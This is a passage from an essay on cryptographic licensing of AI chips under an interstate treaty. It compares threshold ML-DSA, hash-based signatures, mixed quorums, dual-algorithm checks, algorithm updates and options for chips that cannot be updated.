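Hash-based signatures also look safer since December 2026, when, days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto reports that the company saw no practical break but had become somewhat less confident in the standard over the long run. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), the cryptographer Ben-Sasson saw no immediate threat but warned against dismissing the result. Valsorda calls it completely theoretical and finds it reassuring, because it suggests that AI companies have looked hard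 at ML-DSA and found nothing worse. That is a fair point for a web server, whose owner can install another algorithm next year, but less comforting for a chip that has to rely on ML-DSA until 2036.

### Can a quorum sign with them?

States that use the multi-signature design can adopt any of these algorithms, because each state signs alone. The threshold-signature design is harder to switch to them. States can split a Schnorr signature because its formula, z = r + c·s, uses only addition and multiplication. Hashing doesn't preserve this structure, since the hash of a sum can't be calculated from the hashes of its parts.

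*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* cites a proof by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that no threshold protocol for hash-based signatures can treat the hash function as a black box. The holders would have to compute every hash jointly, step by step, without revealing its input, which is far too slow. Another approach avoids this but needs a trusted party or a very large amount of stored data. States that choose hash-based signatures will therefore probably have to use separate keys and give up the protection against gradual theft that a refresh provides.

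ML-DSA uses the same formula as Schnorr, z = y + c·s, with y as the random number, but every number in z must be small. Suppose y lies between −10 and 10, and c·s between −2 and 2. A z of 12 would reveal that c·s is 2. The signer therefore publishes z only if it lies between −8 and 8, and otherwise starts again. Within that range, every value is equally likely whatever the secret is.

Shamir's weights interfere with this. If States 1, 2 and 5 sign under a three-of-five rule, State 1's weight is 5/2. ML-DSA works modulo 8,380,417, where 5/2 becomes 4,190,211. Multiplying a small number by such a weight usually gives a large one, so if each state applied its weight before publishing its result, nearly every signing attempt would fail.

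*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) solves this by having the states share y using the same kind of curve as for the private key. Each state publishes its share of y plus c times its share of s, without a weight, and whoever combines the results applies the weights. The weighted sum is still y + c·s, which is small, and an unmodified chip that checks ordinary ML-DSA signatures would accept it.

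Kao's program produced a valid three-of-five signature in 5.8 milliseconds with a trusted hardware module, and in about 22 milliseconds without one. It handled groups of up to 32-of-45. Between 21% and 45% of attempts succeeded, about the same rate as ordinary ML-DSA or higher, so a signature takes three or four attempts on average. Each participant sends about 12.3 kilobytes per attempt. At 23,000 licences a second, each signing state would send roughly a gigabyte a second, including failed attempts.

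Several details make the scheme less suitable for rival governments than these figures suggest:

- A trusted dealer creates the shares, so somebody holds the whole key at the start.
- The fastest version relies on a hardware module that all the states would have to trust.
- The fully distributed version can hide all of the signers' intermediate values only if at least two of them are honest. With three signers and two compromised states, only one is left. Having four states sign would fix this, but then two absent states could block a licence.
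- The security proof allows for a loss of up to 0.007 bits per signing session in small groups. About 27,000 sessions could use up all 192 bits of security, which at the licensing rate would take little more than a second.

The last point is a limitation of the proof, not an attack, and better mathematics may remove it. For now, the proof gives useful assurance for a long-term key that signs a few times a year, but none for a key that signs licences continuously.

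Kao's main aim was to support large groups, which a treaty among five states doesn't need. His comparison lists two other schemes, one by del Pino and Niot and one by Celi and colleagues, that allow thresholds of up to six and produce standard signatures. Both let the participants create the key without a dealer, so they may suit a small treaty better. The first takes three rounds of messages and the second takes six.

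None of these protocols has an official standard. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invited researchers in January to submit threshold versions of NIST's algorithms, including ML-DSA and the hash-based signatures. The resulting signatures must pass ordinary verification, and submitters must discuss how holders can recover from an attacker who moves from one to another. Teams first present a preview, then submit a full specification with working code and measurements for public analysis. On the project's web page, *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, NIST says only that it will consider writing recommendations. A state that needs an approved threshold protocol before it agrees to a chip design could wait years.

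### Quorums that use different algorithms

States that sign separately can use different algorithms. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* proposes mixed quorums, in which the device that checks the signatures looks up each member's key and algorithm. A member can then move from ECDSA to ML-DSA or SLH-DSA by registering a new public key, without waiting for the others.

According to the paper, the weakest signature scheme in a mixed quorum limits the security of the whole quorum. Approval by three states is supposed to mean that all three agreed. If one of them signs with a broken algorithm, an attacker can forge its signature as if they had stolen its key, and then needs real signatures from only the other two.

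| States with a broken algorithm, under a 3-of-5 rule | Shares an outsider must steal | Shares a member with a sound key must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 |

A slow transition is therefore dangerous even if most states have finished it. If two of the five still use P-256, any other member that can break the curve could forge their signatures, add its own and license itself. Deliberately mixing algorithms, however, protects against an unexpected break in one of them. If all five states relied on ML-DSA, a flaw in it would let an outsider forge every signature. If two used ML-DSA, two used SLH-DSA and one used P-384, no single discovery would give an outsider a quorum.

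The same paper also adds a *threshold seal*, which doesn't depend on signatures. For each approval, the members share a secret straight line in advance. They calculate a position x from the message, and at least m of them reveal their shares so that the verifier can find the line's value at x. Someone who has broken every member's signature algorithm still can't produce the seal without the shares, and the members can refresh the shares of lines they haven't used.

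This design would be ideal for AI chips if they were all connected. Each approval reveals the line it uses, so the verifier must never accept the same line twice. A blockchain can enforce that with one public record. But the owner of an AI chip could keep it offline until the states approved an update, then use the revealed line and the broken signatures to give that chip a false update. The design is therefore better suited to a central machine that holds a master key than to millions of separate chips.

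### Chips that check two algorithms

A mixed quorum is weak because the attacker can choose which signatures to forge. If a chip requires both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one from each signer, the attacker has to break both algorithms. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that people should always add post-quantum cryptography to elliptic curves instead of replacing them, mainly because new software contains bugs. In June he posted a paper estimating how many ML-DSA keys such bugs will make breakable.

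A P-256 signature adds only 64 bytes to ML-DSA's 3,309, but it adds less protection if P-256 is already weak. It might be better for a new chip to combine ML-DSA with a hash-based signature, at least for updates. The chip also has to require both signatures, because if it accepts either one, perhaps to ease the transition, an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm.

Petrie applies a similar idea inside the chip. Different blocks would use different algorithms, some of them quantum-resistant, and the chip would compute correctly only if nearly all of them had valid licences. Someone who could forge ECDSA licences would still have to disable the remaining blocks by hand. How much work that takes depends on the mix of algorithms. If 900 of 1,000 blocks used ECDSA, only 100 would be left to disable.

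Some blocks would avoid public-key cryptography. In one variant, the factory stores a secret 256-bit key in the block, the authorizer keeps a copy, and a licence is the block's random number encrypted with that key using the standard cipher AES-256. Known quantum attacks don't threaten keys of this length. But the chip would contain a secret that someone could extract, so Petrie would give every block a different key. A state with its own key in each of a billion blocks would have to guard either a 32-gigabyte list of keys or a master key from which to calculate them. The factory would also have to load the keys without learning them.

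Another variant needs no cipher. Each block contains 10,000 random bits that the authorizer also knows, and a licence has to state the 50 that the block specifies. With monthly licences and a few restarts, a block would reveal at most 5,000 bits in five years. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about half of the next 50 and have to guess the other 25, with about 33 million possibilities. If the block allowed one guess a second, trying them all would take about a year and yield one month's licence. Petrie doesn't explain how several states would share these bits. Giving each state its own set would work, but five states would need 50,000 bits in every block.

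Mixing blocks makes forgery harder but sabotage easier, because states that lost the secrets for even one type of block could no longer license the chip properly.

### Who may change the algorithm?

One possible solution is a chip that can load a new algorithm, which a flexHEG processor could do because it runs ordinary programs. The chip checks the update with its old algorithm, so the states have to install the new one before anyone can break the old one. Once the old one is broken, an attacker can sign updates too. The chip also has to stop accepting the old algorithm completely, or an attacker who breaks it later can still forge signatures the chip will accept.

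Making the signature algorithm replaceable also gives more power to whoever holds the update key. Replacing a public key leaves the rest of the check in place, but replacing the checking program can introduce a hidden flaw or make the chip approve every licence. Reviewers might notice a program that approves everything, but they could all miss a subtle weakness in new cryptographic code. A thief with a quorum of update shares could install such a program without breaking the signature algorithm. A state whose experts wrote the new algorithm might not need to steal shares, because those experts could hide a weakness in it.

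A sensible compromise would be to fix the algorithm that checks updates and let the states change the one that checks licences. LMS or XMSS would suit the fixed part because the hash functions they rely on are less likely to fail than the mathematics of lattices or elliptic curves, and the NSA already recommends both for signing firmware. Five years of weekly updates would use only 260 signatures, so a tree with 1,024 keys would be enough for each state. Designers could restrict updates further by building several licence algorithms into the chip and letting the states choose only among those.

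Petrie's blocks have no room for general programs, so their designers have to choose the signature algorithm well at the start. They could at least hide the public keys that aren't yet in use. If the factory stored only the fingerprint of a reserve key, an attacker couldn't start calculating its private half until the states revealed the public half in a licence. This helps if the calculation takes months, but not if it takes minutes, as the March estimate suggests it would on a quantum computer.

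### Chips that cannot be changed

If someone breaks the signature algorithm in chips already in use, the states can't repair the signature check. According to Otto, the NSA's advisory tells operators to decide what to do with equipment they can't update. Garrett faces this problem with older security modules in ordinary computers. Many of these modules support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. He reasons that a weak key in such a module may still be safer than a strong key on a disk, as long as breaking the key costs more than extracting it from the module, which costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

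That reasoning doesn't apply to licences. A key in one of Garrett's modules protects one computer, whereas a licence key may control a million AI chips, so an attacker could justify spending millions of dollars to break it. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would raise the total price of an attack, but only if breaking each key remained expensive.

The states could add a second licence check to chips whose first check is broken. New firmware could require another licence, signed with an algorithm that is still secure, provided that the chip's check on firmware was also still secure. Petrie and Aarne also describe devices that could be fitted to existing hardware, such as a replacement network controller that monitors the chip's traffic, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. They note that an attacker could separate a retrofitted part from the chip more easily than a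 built-in one. Owners of hidden chips wouldn't install the new firmware or the devices.

For registered chips, inspectors could replace the cryptography with physical control. They could move the most powerful chips to monitored data centers, check how much those chips had run, and buy back or destroy the rest. They should start with the newest chips, which would stay useful for frontier training the longest. The states should also keep issuing licences to honest owners. Otherwise those owners' chips would stop, while anyone who could forge a signature could keep theirs running.
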